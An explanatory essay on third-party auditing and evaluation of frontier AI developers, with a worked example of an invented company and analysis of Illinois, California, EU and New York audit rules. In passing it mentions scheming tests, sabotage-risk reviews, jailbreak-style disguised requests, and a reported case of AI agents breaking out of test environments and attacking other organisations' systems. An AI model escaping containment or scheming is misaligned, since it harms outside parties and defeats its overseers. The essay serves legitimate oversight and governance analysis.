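# Third-party AI audits for legal compliance and technical assistance for safer AI development

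## What auditors, evaluators and technical advisers each do

In third-party AI assessment, an organisation outside an AI company examines the company's systems or conduct. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some outsiders check whether a developer complies with a law, a standard or its own promises, and report to people who need to know. Some measure what a model can do. Others work for the developer, finding faults and helping to fix them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, uses one umbrella term for nearly all of this work, and lawmakers often do the same.

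The loose use of "auditor" and "evaluator" began to matter a good deal in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in the same month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed placing outside evaluators inside their companies, and President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged developers to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Those two roles can be very different. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and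 "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different work. Jefferson Public Radio describes evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", which an accountant would consider close to the opposite of an audit.

Larkmoor, an invented developer, claims in its safety framework that its chat model refuses requests for help with weapons. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks. A regulator and an insurer would like to know whether to believe the claim, and Larkmoor's own engineers would too, for different reasons.

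### Three parties to an audit, two to assistance

The structure of an audit comes from accounting. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, names three parties: a responsible party, which answers for the subject of the audit; a practitioner, who examines it; and users, who rely on the result. Larkmoor is the responsible party, an audit firm is the practitioner, and the regulator and the insurer are users.

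Each party's role depends on whose confidence the work is meant to raise, not on who pays, since either Larkmoor or the users may hire the auditor. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts. Its definition of assurance requires a conclusion designed to raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". Those users can belong to the same company. For example, a board's audit committee may order a report, usually with shareholders in mind. But a study that only Larkmoor's safety engineers will read does not qualify as assurance, however thorough it is.

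Assistance has no such users. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing* (2016) also describes assurance work as involving three parties, and leaves its nature and scope to the auditor. In an older edition of the Institute's standards, consulting generally involves only the adviser and the client, who agree on the scope. The Institute (2024) now calls this work "advisory services", which include counsel, facilitation and training that improve an organisation without taking over its management. The Institute writes for auditors on a company's own staff, but the same difference in the number of parties applies to outside auditors and advisers. ISAE 3000 likewise does not treat consulting as assurance.

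If Larkmoor asks an adviser to exclude its new voice product, the adviser can agree. An auditor given the same restriction must decide whether they can still reach any conclusion about Larkmoor's claim, and may have to withdraw. More generally, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) says that the assurance an assessment gives depends partly on whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and which findings are released.

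### Assessment, evaluation, verification, audit, certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to define these terms for frontier developers. Assessment is its broadest term and covers any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses those properties. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether one specific claim or commitment is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. Under the paper's definition, a frontier AI audit also requires deep and secure access to non-public information.

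Suppose Larkmoor has published a refusal rate of 99 per cent. Evaluation means sending the model a thousand requests for help with weapons and counting the refusals. Verification means comparing the published figure with Larkmoor's own test logs. An auditor may do both, but must then judge the results against criteria (the legal clauses, standards or commitments used as the benchmark) and report a conclusion. Measuring the refusal rate doesn't show whether Larkmoor passes unless somebody has set a minimum rate.

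AI researchers tend to use "evaluation" more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues do, to mean tests of what a model can do or tends to do. People usually have this narrower sense in mind when they call METR or Apollo Research an evaluator.

Certification goes further. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes proposals for verification organisations to certify models, which means formally declaring that they meet specific claims or requirements. If the requirement limits a model's behaviour and the evidence comes from tests, the certificate is behavioural. An example is a certificate that Larkmoor's model gives harmful answers to fewer than one in a hundred weapons requests of a stated kind. Certificates are convenient because readers see the verdict without the evidence, but this also makes them dangerous. Accountants guard against this with ISAE 3000, under which an auditor may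 not report by a symbol alone and must make a written report available wherever the symbol appears.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Developers instead classify this work by what it adds to their own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, lists three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks work that the developer has already done. For Larkmoor, the assessor could rerun the same thousand requests with the same scoring rules to see whether the model again refuses 99 per cent. The assessor could also check whether those requests resemble what someone trying to make a weapon would type, or only test general chemistry. Or the assessor could look for flaws in the argument that a model with a 99 per cent refusal rate is safe to release. Each check misses something.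 A reviewer of methods will not catch a bug in the test code, though a replication might expose it. A reviewer of the argument relies on documents that describe how the safeguards should work, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

In robustness work, the outside assessor uses its own methods to check whether Larkmoor's conclusion holds. It writes new tests or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would.

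In supplementation, an outsider adds expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. Larkmoor might hire toxicologists to write test questions because it employs none. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such work is "less about evaluating claims" than about designing a specialised test or adding capacity in a busy period. This is assistance in the two-party sense, because Larkmoor both needs the work and receives it, and nobody outside the company receives a conclusion. Toxicologists who wrote the questions have not confirmed anything about the answers. If Larkmoor then writes in its launch document that "external experts contributed to testing", a reader cannot tell whether those experts checked the company's work or did some of it.

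Confirmation can also become assistance. The Frontier Model Forum advises that a review of methods is most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design, and that a review of the safety argument works best with repeated feedback between reviewers and developer. This is sensible advice for getting a better test, but it means the reviewer ends up judging something she helped to shape. Because the Forum leaves regulatory compliance out of its scheme, its three functions describe work that developers choose to commission, not audits that the law requires.

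### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, classifies assessors differently, by whether they generate facts or analyse evidence. Those who generate facts produce new information, such as a test score, a list of successful attacks or proof that a company's network can be broken into. Those who analyse evidence take facts, mostly from the developer, and draw a conclusion about risk. METR has done both, generating facts when it runs tests for dangerous capabilities and analysing evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

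Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to both run the tests and weigh the whole case. The two jobs take different skills, and he suspects that outsiders will produce only a small share of the important facts during the period of greatest risk, so an analyst will usually be several steps removed from any single test. On this view, the people who try to break into Larkmoor's servers gain little from having the same employer as the people who weigh the whole case. He finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two jobs as one.

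Brundage and colleagues do so to avoid what they call abstraction error, which is treating a test of one component in isolation as if it settled the risk from the whole organisation. A perfect refusal rate gives little assurance if a thief can copy Larkmoor's model and train the refusals away. Someone therefore needs to consider the findings together, but it does not follow that the same people must produce them all. Brundage and colleagues also allow a lead auditor to subcontract to specialists, or several bodies to audit as a consortium. Under those arrangements, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to organise the work.

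The distinction also affects what a reader can check. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, for cases where a report's conclusion rests on facts that are not in the report. An analyst who has read Larkmoor's confidential logs may be able to tell the public little more than that, on private evidence, things look fine. Testers also withhold information, though often to protect their own test material rather than the company's secrets.

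### Who does the work

The specialist evaluators are small and, according to CNBC, mostly nonprofit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests for dangerous capabilities and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research is best known for tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. Brundage and colleagues credit these bodies' pre-release tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed, so a government test can also give developers free technical help.

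AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is Miles Brundage's organisation and works on how audits of frontier AI should run. Certification firms such as UL Solutions test products against written standards. Accounting firms know much less about language models than the others, but they have established rules on evidence, independence and reporting.

Staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, though not as spokesmen for their employers. Its definitions are clear and useful, but they come in large part from people whose organisations would do the auditing, and other writers can use the words differently.

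### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, which differ in how strong a conclusion the auditor gives. In a reasonable assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." The words "in all material respects" allow for lapses too small to affect the decisions of those who rely on the report. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that, in the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company broke the law in any material way. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of certified public accountants (ICPAK), describes the same two levels for audits of sustainability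 reports.

Under the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, an auditor who gives a conclusion in the negative form must still plan for a level of assurance that raises users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". If the evidence falls short of that, the auditor cannot give even the limited conclusion, whether or not a problem turned up. The summary of work is also usually longer in a limited engagement, because readers need to know where the auditor looked to judge what "nothing came to our attention" means. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues equate reasonable assurance with the second step of their proposed four-step scale for frontier audits.

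The auditor can measure Larkmoor's refusal rate directly, or Larkmoor can measure it and have the auditor check the figure. Accountants call the second arrangement an attestation engagement, and it is close to what the Forum calls confirmation. Either arrangement can provide limited or reasonable assurance.

### One claim, three engagements

Suppose a law requires Larkmoor to follow its own safety framework. In it, Larkmoor promises a weapons test before every release, at most one harmful answer per hundred requests, and a named executive's signature.

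A compliance auditor has to determine whether Larkmoor kept those promises over the past year. She lists the year's six releases, compares their dates with the test records, traces a sample of results back to the raw logs and interviews the executive who signed. She is not required to attack the model. She finds that one release went live two days before its test finished. She has to judge whether that lapse is material and, if it is, qualify her opinion. Her report goes to the regulator.

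The behavioural tester instead measures how often the model now on sale helps with weapons. He sends it 2,000 requests, many of them disguised as fiction or spread over a long conversation, and specialists grade the answers. They judge 30 answers harmful, a rate of 1.5 per cent. Larkmoor had found a rate of 0.4 per cent using plain requests. The tester reports his rate with the model version, the kinds of request and the grading rules, because the number is nearly useless without them. He has no grounds to certify that the model stays under one per cent on requests of this kind.

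Larkmoor then asks a technical adviser to reduce the number of failures. She reads the thirty failures and notices that twenty-four came late in long conversations that began innocently. She suggests new training examples and a filter that checks the whole conversation instead of only the last message. After the repair, the model gives five harmful answers to the same 2,000 requests. She gives Larkmoor a private memo and the improved model. Larkmoor should not use the five out of 2,000 in a public claim, because it has now tuned its model on those requests, and only new ones would show how well the repair works more generally.

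All three can be right at once. Larkmoor may have broadly complied with the law while selling a model that fails more often than it reported and preparing another that will fail less often. A regulator who reads only the audit learns that the company followed its procedure, which is useful, but learns little about whether a determined user can get help with a weapon from the model.

The roles also involve a trade-off in what each can get from the company. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, organisations tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Larkmoor's engineers have good reason to show the adviser their worst failures, but much less reason to volunteer them to the auditor, who may have to report them to the regulator.

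## Auditing an AI developer against the law

A compliance auditor relies mainly on records the company creates in its ordinary work. Until 2026, no American state required frontier developers to let an independent auditor examine those records. California and New York made developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but largely trusted them to describe their own conduct. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from transparency to verification.

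No Illinois audits have been completed because the duty has not yet begun, but auditors already use the same method to check companies against privacy, banking and workplace rules. Larkmoor, the invented developer, can serve as an example of how the method would work.

### From a promise to a finding

Larkmoor promises in its framework to complete a risk evaluation before every release. In 2028 the company makes twelve releases, and an auditor has to find out whether it completed an evaluation before each one.

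She first turns the promise into a criterion that two people could apply to the same records and get the same answer. "Release" might mean a new model, an update to an old one, or a preview for fifty chosen customers. She can borrow the definition of "deploy" from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is to make a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. Under that definition, the preview counts, but lending the model to an outside tester does not. "Completed" might mean that the tests have finished running, or that somebody has read and signed the results. She decides that every new or substantially modified model must have a signed evaluation report before the first outside customer can use it.

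If Larkmoor had promised only "appropriate evaluation at suitable points", the auditor could not have written a reliable criterion from it. ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, requires criteria to be reliable, meaning that different auditors can apply them consistently, and this promise is too vague for that. She would have to agree on an interpretation with Larkmoor and disclose it, or decline to give a conclusion on that clause.

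Next she needs a complete list of releases, so she builds one from server logs, customer bills and public announcements, and finds twelve. She doesn't take the list from the safety team, because a release that skipped its evaluation is likely to be missing from that team's files.

For each release she then collects the evaluation report, the raw test output, the message approving the launch, and the server's record of when customers first had access. Anyone can change the date on a document, so she gives more weight to timestamps from systems that the safety team does not control. She also separately interviews the person who ran the tests, the release manager, and the executive who signs the reports. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, but they help her understand odd records and decide where else to look. When the release manager takes her through one launch from start to finish,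 she learns that product managers can publish a model in an emergency without the safety team's approval, which is not in any of the written procedures.

Auditors use the word "control" for any procedure meant to prevent or catch a lapse. Larkmoor's main control is a release gate, software that blocks a launch until someone enters the number of a signed evaluation. To test whether the control exists, the auditor reads the gate's settings and watches it block an engineer's attempt to launch a dummy model without a number. A gate installed last week would pass the same test, so she also compares the dates for the actual releases to check whether the control operated all year.

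The auditor can check all twelve releases, but with thousands of items she would need a sample, and a small sample can miss violations. Suppose Larkmoor also promises to review every change to its safety filters, and staff skip the review for 5 per cent of changes. A random sample of 25 changes would contain no skipped reviews about 28 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). To be 95 per cent confident that staff skip fewer than 5 per cent of reviews, she would need a random sample of 59 changes, all of them reviewed. She also has to draw the sample herself, since Larkmoor would know which changes to leave out.

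Eleven of the twelve releases pass. Customers had access to the remaining one on 3 June, but the executive did not sign its evaluation until 14 June.

She now has to grade this finding. One late evaluation in twelve is about 8 per cent, but the percentage matters less than which release was affected and why. If it was a small update that added support for Welsh, she may treat the eleven-day delay as minor. The same delay is serious if the release was the most capable model of the year and a product manager used the emergency route to launch before a competitor. Product managers could also have used that route to bypass the gate for the other eleven releases but chose not to, so their restraint, as well as the control, contributed to the good record. She records two findings, a late evaluation and a gate that staff can bypass.

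Before reporting, the auditor shows Larkmoor the facts so that it can correct errors, but it can't choose the grade. Under the Illinois law, she must then state whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The law doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so another competent auditor could grade the June release differently.

### What eleven out of twelve proves

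The auditor has good evidence that signed evaluation reports existed before eleven launches in 2028. She also has evidence that Larkmoor has a working process and that one launch did not go through it. These findings are useful, since many promises fail because nobody does the promised work. A company that expects an outsider to check its dates is also more likely to keep to them.

But suppose that each evaluation consisted of forty multiple-choice chemistry questions and took one afternoon. The criterion required only that a signed evaluation report exist, and it did. The auditor might mention that the tests looked weak, but she could not call them a deviation, because Larkmoor never promised anything better. The late evaluation in June might even have been the best of the twelve, if the safety team used the extra days to try hundreds of disguised requests, yet a table of dates would show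 it as the only failure.

The auditor would need quality criteria to judge the evaluations themselves. These might specify how many requests, and what kinds, the testers must send, how hard they must try to get past the safeguards, who grades the answers, and what result stops a launch. Larkmoor could write such criteria into its framework, or a legislature or standards body could impose them. Without them, the figure of eleven out of twelve shows only how often the evaluations were done on time. It also covers only one year, and Larkmoor could remove the gate the following January.

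### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

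From the same date, the company must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the measures that reduce the danger, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and risks from using models inside the company. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

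The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Besides the framework, Section 10 requires the company to:

- review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
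- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers appear in other sections of the Act, so the auditor does not have to check them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a Skadden law firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, which is broader than the Act's text. The auditor can still examine incident handling indirectly, because the company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must comply with that framework. If Larkmoor promises in its framework to report incidents promptly, the auditor can check whether it does.

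The rule against misleading statements similarly lets her question the quality of the testing. If Larkmoor's transparency report describes forty multiple-choice questions as "extensive testing", she can ask whether this is materially misleading. This is only a partial remedy, because the Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and Larkmoor could comply by describing its testing more modestly.

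The first audits will be limited in what they can show because the duties to have a framework and to have it audited begin on the same day. The Act also does not say how long a period each audit must cover. An auditor who arrives in the spring of 2028 could check that Larkmoor's release gate exists, but would have only a few months of launches to check whether it works. Companies that already publish frameworks under the California and New York laws will have longer records, which a careful auditor would ask to see.

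The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company publishes under the Act. But the company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they also make it harder for the auditor to keep the evidence behind her conclusions and for anyone else to check her work.

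The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company chooses the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the company redact that version too. The regulator may therefore know little more than the public about why the auditor reached a given conclusion.

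A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement the law forbids faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the published report may worry executives more than the fine. The law does not penalise a company or delay a launch because of an unfavourable report. Such a report matters mainly as evidence that the company broke its framework, a violation the attorney general can pursue.

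It is less clear who will do the audits. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety. In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a settled body of rules. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is somewhat overstated, since accounting firms know how to audit, specialist evaluators have the technical knowledge, and the two could work together. But no such team has yet audited a frontier developer under a statute like this one, and the first few will have to decide for themselves what counts as best practice.

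### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California regulated auditors before requiring any audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq describes as two tiers, with compulsory registration for auditors and an optional state credential above it.

Under California's AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must list the California laws under which it works, submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. It must keep its evidence for ten years, may not audit its own work, and can lose its registration for breaking the rules. The public can report misconduct to the agency. Licensed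 accountants can meet the reporting and independence requirements by following their own professional standards, which suits the large accounting firms.

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking Larkmoor's release gate would qualify if state law requires Larkmoor to keep its promise to evaluate. On a plain reading, a laboratory that tests the model's knowledge of weapons and publishes a score would not be conducting a covered audit, because it examines the model rather than the company's compliance controls. Some of the best-known evaluators could therefore continue much of their work without registering.

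AB 1405 also prescribes what a report must contain, and the list differs from Illinois's in useful ways.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10 | The results, with the documents that support them, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the audit's scope |
| Failures | Material deviations, with an explanation and rationale | Each deficiency the auditor identifies |
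| Remedies | Recommendations for better policies and processes | Technical, operational or governance measures, where appropriate |
| Method and limits | The methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | Scope, objectives, matters within scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in evidence or access |
| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including the authority of senior staff | No separate item, since controls are the subject of the audit |
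| People | Names of audit staff, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them | No separate item |
| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law |
| First recipient | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The audited company |

California has the better rule on disclosing an audit's limits. If Larkmoor refused to show the auditor the records of its emergency launches, the auditor would have to disclose that gap in a California report. In an Illinois report, the auditor would have to describe the information reviewed, and readers would have to notice what was missing. Illinois does more for the public in another respect, because California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to deliver the report only to the company.

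SB 813 creates the optional credential, which allows the agency to designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after a lapse in cybersecurity or a material misrepresentation in an audit report, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding.

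Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though SB 813 gives an audit some relevance in a later lawsuit. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, yet an IVO need not audit compliance with state law in order to register. The likely purpose is to leave room for organisations that assess risk directly. If so, an "IVO assessment" of Larkmoor could be a compliance audit, a series of attacks on its model or a review of its safety argument, and a reader could not tell which from the credential alone.

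### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. After these incidents, the existing timetable looked slow. According to Mondaq, the order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the opening of the auditor registry from 2029 to 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

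The executive order directed state agencies to recommend changes in the law by 16 November, but it did not require developers to submit to audits. The subjects for recommendation included independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, outside evaluators stationed inside companies, a "kill switch" for dangerous models, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

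Newsom unveiled the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. The central change, according to the governor's announcement published by Random Lengths News, is that the state should set the baseline standards instead of the companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

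The proposal would have the state license IVOs, which would turn the state's standards into test procedures. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would carry out ongoing assessments with sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. That disclosure rule is much stronger than the one in the Illinois law, which lets the developer decide what to redact. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or competence, and the report suggests considering whether officials should assign auditors to companies.

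Other recommendations would affect what an auditor has to check. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers of large systems would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A compliance auditor could readily check each of these, for example by comparing the time of an incident with the time of the report or by timing a shutdown drill. Proposed limits on using AI to design its successors would be harder to check, because an auditor would first need a workable definition of when an AI system is doing the designing.

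The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them, and legislators could first propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. The recommendations mark a change in Newsom's position, since in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a shutdown capability.

### The European Code and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and to reduce the risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign the code to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests.

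The Code lets a company go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that meets the Code's conditions for comparison. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist, but the company runs the search and judges who is qualified, so regulators will need to look closely at how hard it tried.

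A company could appoint excellent external evaluators while neglecting its other duties under the AI Act. The Code distinguishes between the adequacy of a company's framework, meaning whether its procedures suit the risks, and adherence, meaning whether the company follows them. Signatories must assess both, but may do so themselves. Illinois requires an outsider to check adherence but not adequacy. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act bind companies whether they sign or not. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce those duties with fines.

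The American federal government has relied on encouragement. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, in the wording CNBC reported, treats an outside auditor and an outside evaluator as alternatives. Larkmoor could therefore hire an evaluator for two weeks to test how its model responds to a set of requests, and reasonably claim to have followed the Accord without anyone checking the company's conduct. It could also ignore this part without breaking the law.

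Federal rules could still affect the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent third-party audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The Accord does not meet this test because it only encourages audits.

### Rules that the company wrote itself

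The main objection to these audits is that the company writes the rules the auditor judges it by. Under SB 315, Larkmoor chooses its own danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, which rewards vague promises. Larkmoor promised an evaluation before every release, missed one, and received a finding. A competitor that promised evaluations "where appropriate" and carried them out for half of its releases might receive no finding.

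Larkmoor can also change its framework, but the Act requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If executives expect to miss an evaluation in June, they can amend "every release" to "every major release" and publish the amendment in July. The auditor would then have to apply the original text to the earlier launches and the amended text to the later ones. She should report the change prominently, because a clean conclusion means much less if the company lowered the standard halfway through the year.

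The Illinois audit is still useful despite this objection. The Act fixes the ten topics, so a developer cannot leave out risks from internal use, and publication lets critics compare companies' promises. There is also a good argument for checking adherence even when the promises are imperfect. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues note that outsiders have difficulty knowing whether a company follows its framework at all. They propose that an independent body review this, and they expect the reviews to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company.

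They also acknowledge drawbacks. A reviewer with access to sensitive files is a security risk, the work takes money and staff time, and a bad result can damage a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems. Much of the paper concerns practical choices: who should conduct the review, what evidence they should see, how they should assess compliance, what they should disclose, when they should do it, and how the findings should guide development and deployment. For each choice they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so that a company could start modestly. Illinois has since settled several of these questions by law, but not how the findings should guide development and deployment, so Larkmoor could still launch a new model the day after receiving a damning report.

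Baseline standards set by the state, as in the November recommendations, would meet the objection more directly. If a standard required developers to test disguised requests and long conversations, with specialists grading the answers, Larkmoor's forty chemistry questions would fail immediately. The standard would have to be that specific, because a rule requiring "rigorous testing" would return the decision to the company or give it to whichever IVO wrote the test procedure. California came close to this approach in an earlier draft of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed. That draft would have created a state standards commission and included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" among covered audits. The enacted law contains neither provision.

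A legislature could also require the safeguards themselves to be adequate and have the auditor check that. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm, and its annual audit would have covered that duty. Under the bill, Larkmoor's auditor would have had to check the dates on the evaluation reports and also assess whether forty questions amounted to reasonable care for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

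The public most wants an answer to that question, but two competent auditors are much more likely to disagree about it than about the order of two dates. Disagreement alone is no reason to avoid the question, since financial auditors make a comparable judgement when they decide whether a bank has set aside enough money for bad loans. However, they can compare the bank's estimate with decades of defaults, while an auditor judging safeguards against AI-assisted weapons has no such history.

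## Bias audits, platform audits and product certificates

Auditors of frontier AI have almost no past results to learn from, but other legally required checks have a track record. New York City has enforced a bias audit requirement for hiring software since July 2023. The first yearly audits of large online platforms under European Union law appeared in late 2024, and European product law has relied on private certifiers for decades. The results are mixed, and the worst failures came more from decisions about who needed an audit and what the auditor had to examine than from calculation errors.

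### The impact ratio

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and notices to candidates. The auditor must be independent, the audit can be no more than a year old, and the employer must post a summary online.

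The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moved forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 36 of 180 in another, the rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.30, or about 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

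When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) object that these figures do not represent how employers use the tools, since each employer can set its own cut-off. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, nearly all of them could come from one group even though two groups have equal shares above the median, and so an impact ratio of 1.

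A ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, under which American federal agencies generally treat a ratio under 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. To reach 0.8 in the example, the software would have had to advance 44 people from the second group, eight more than it did.

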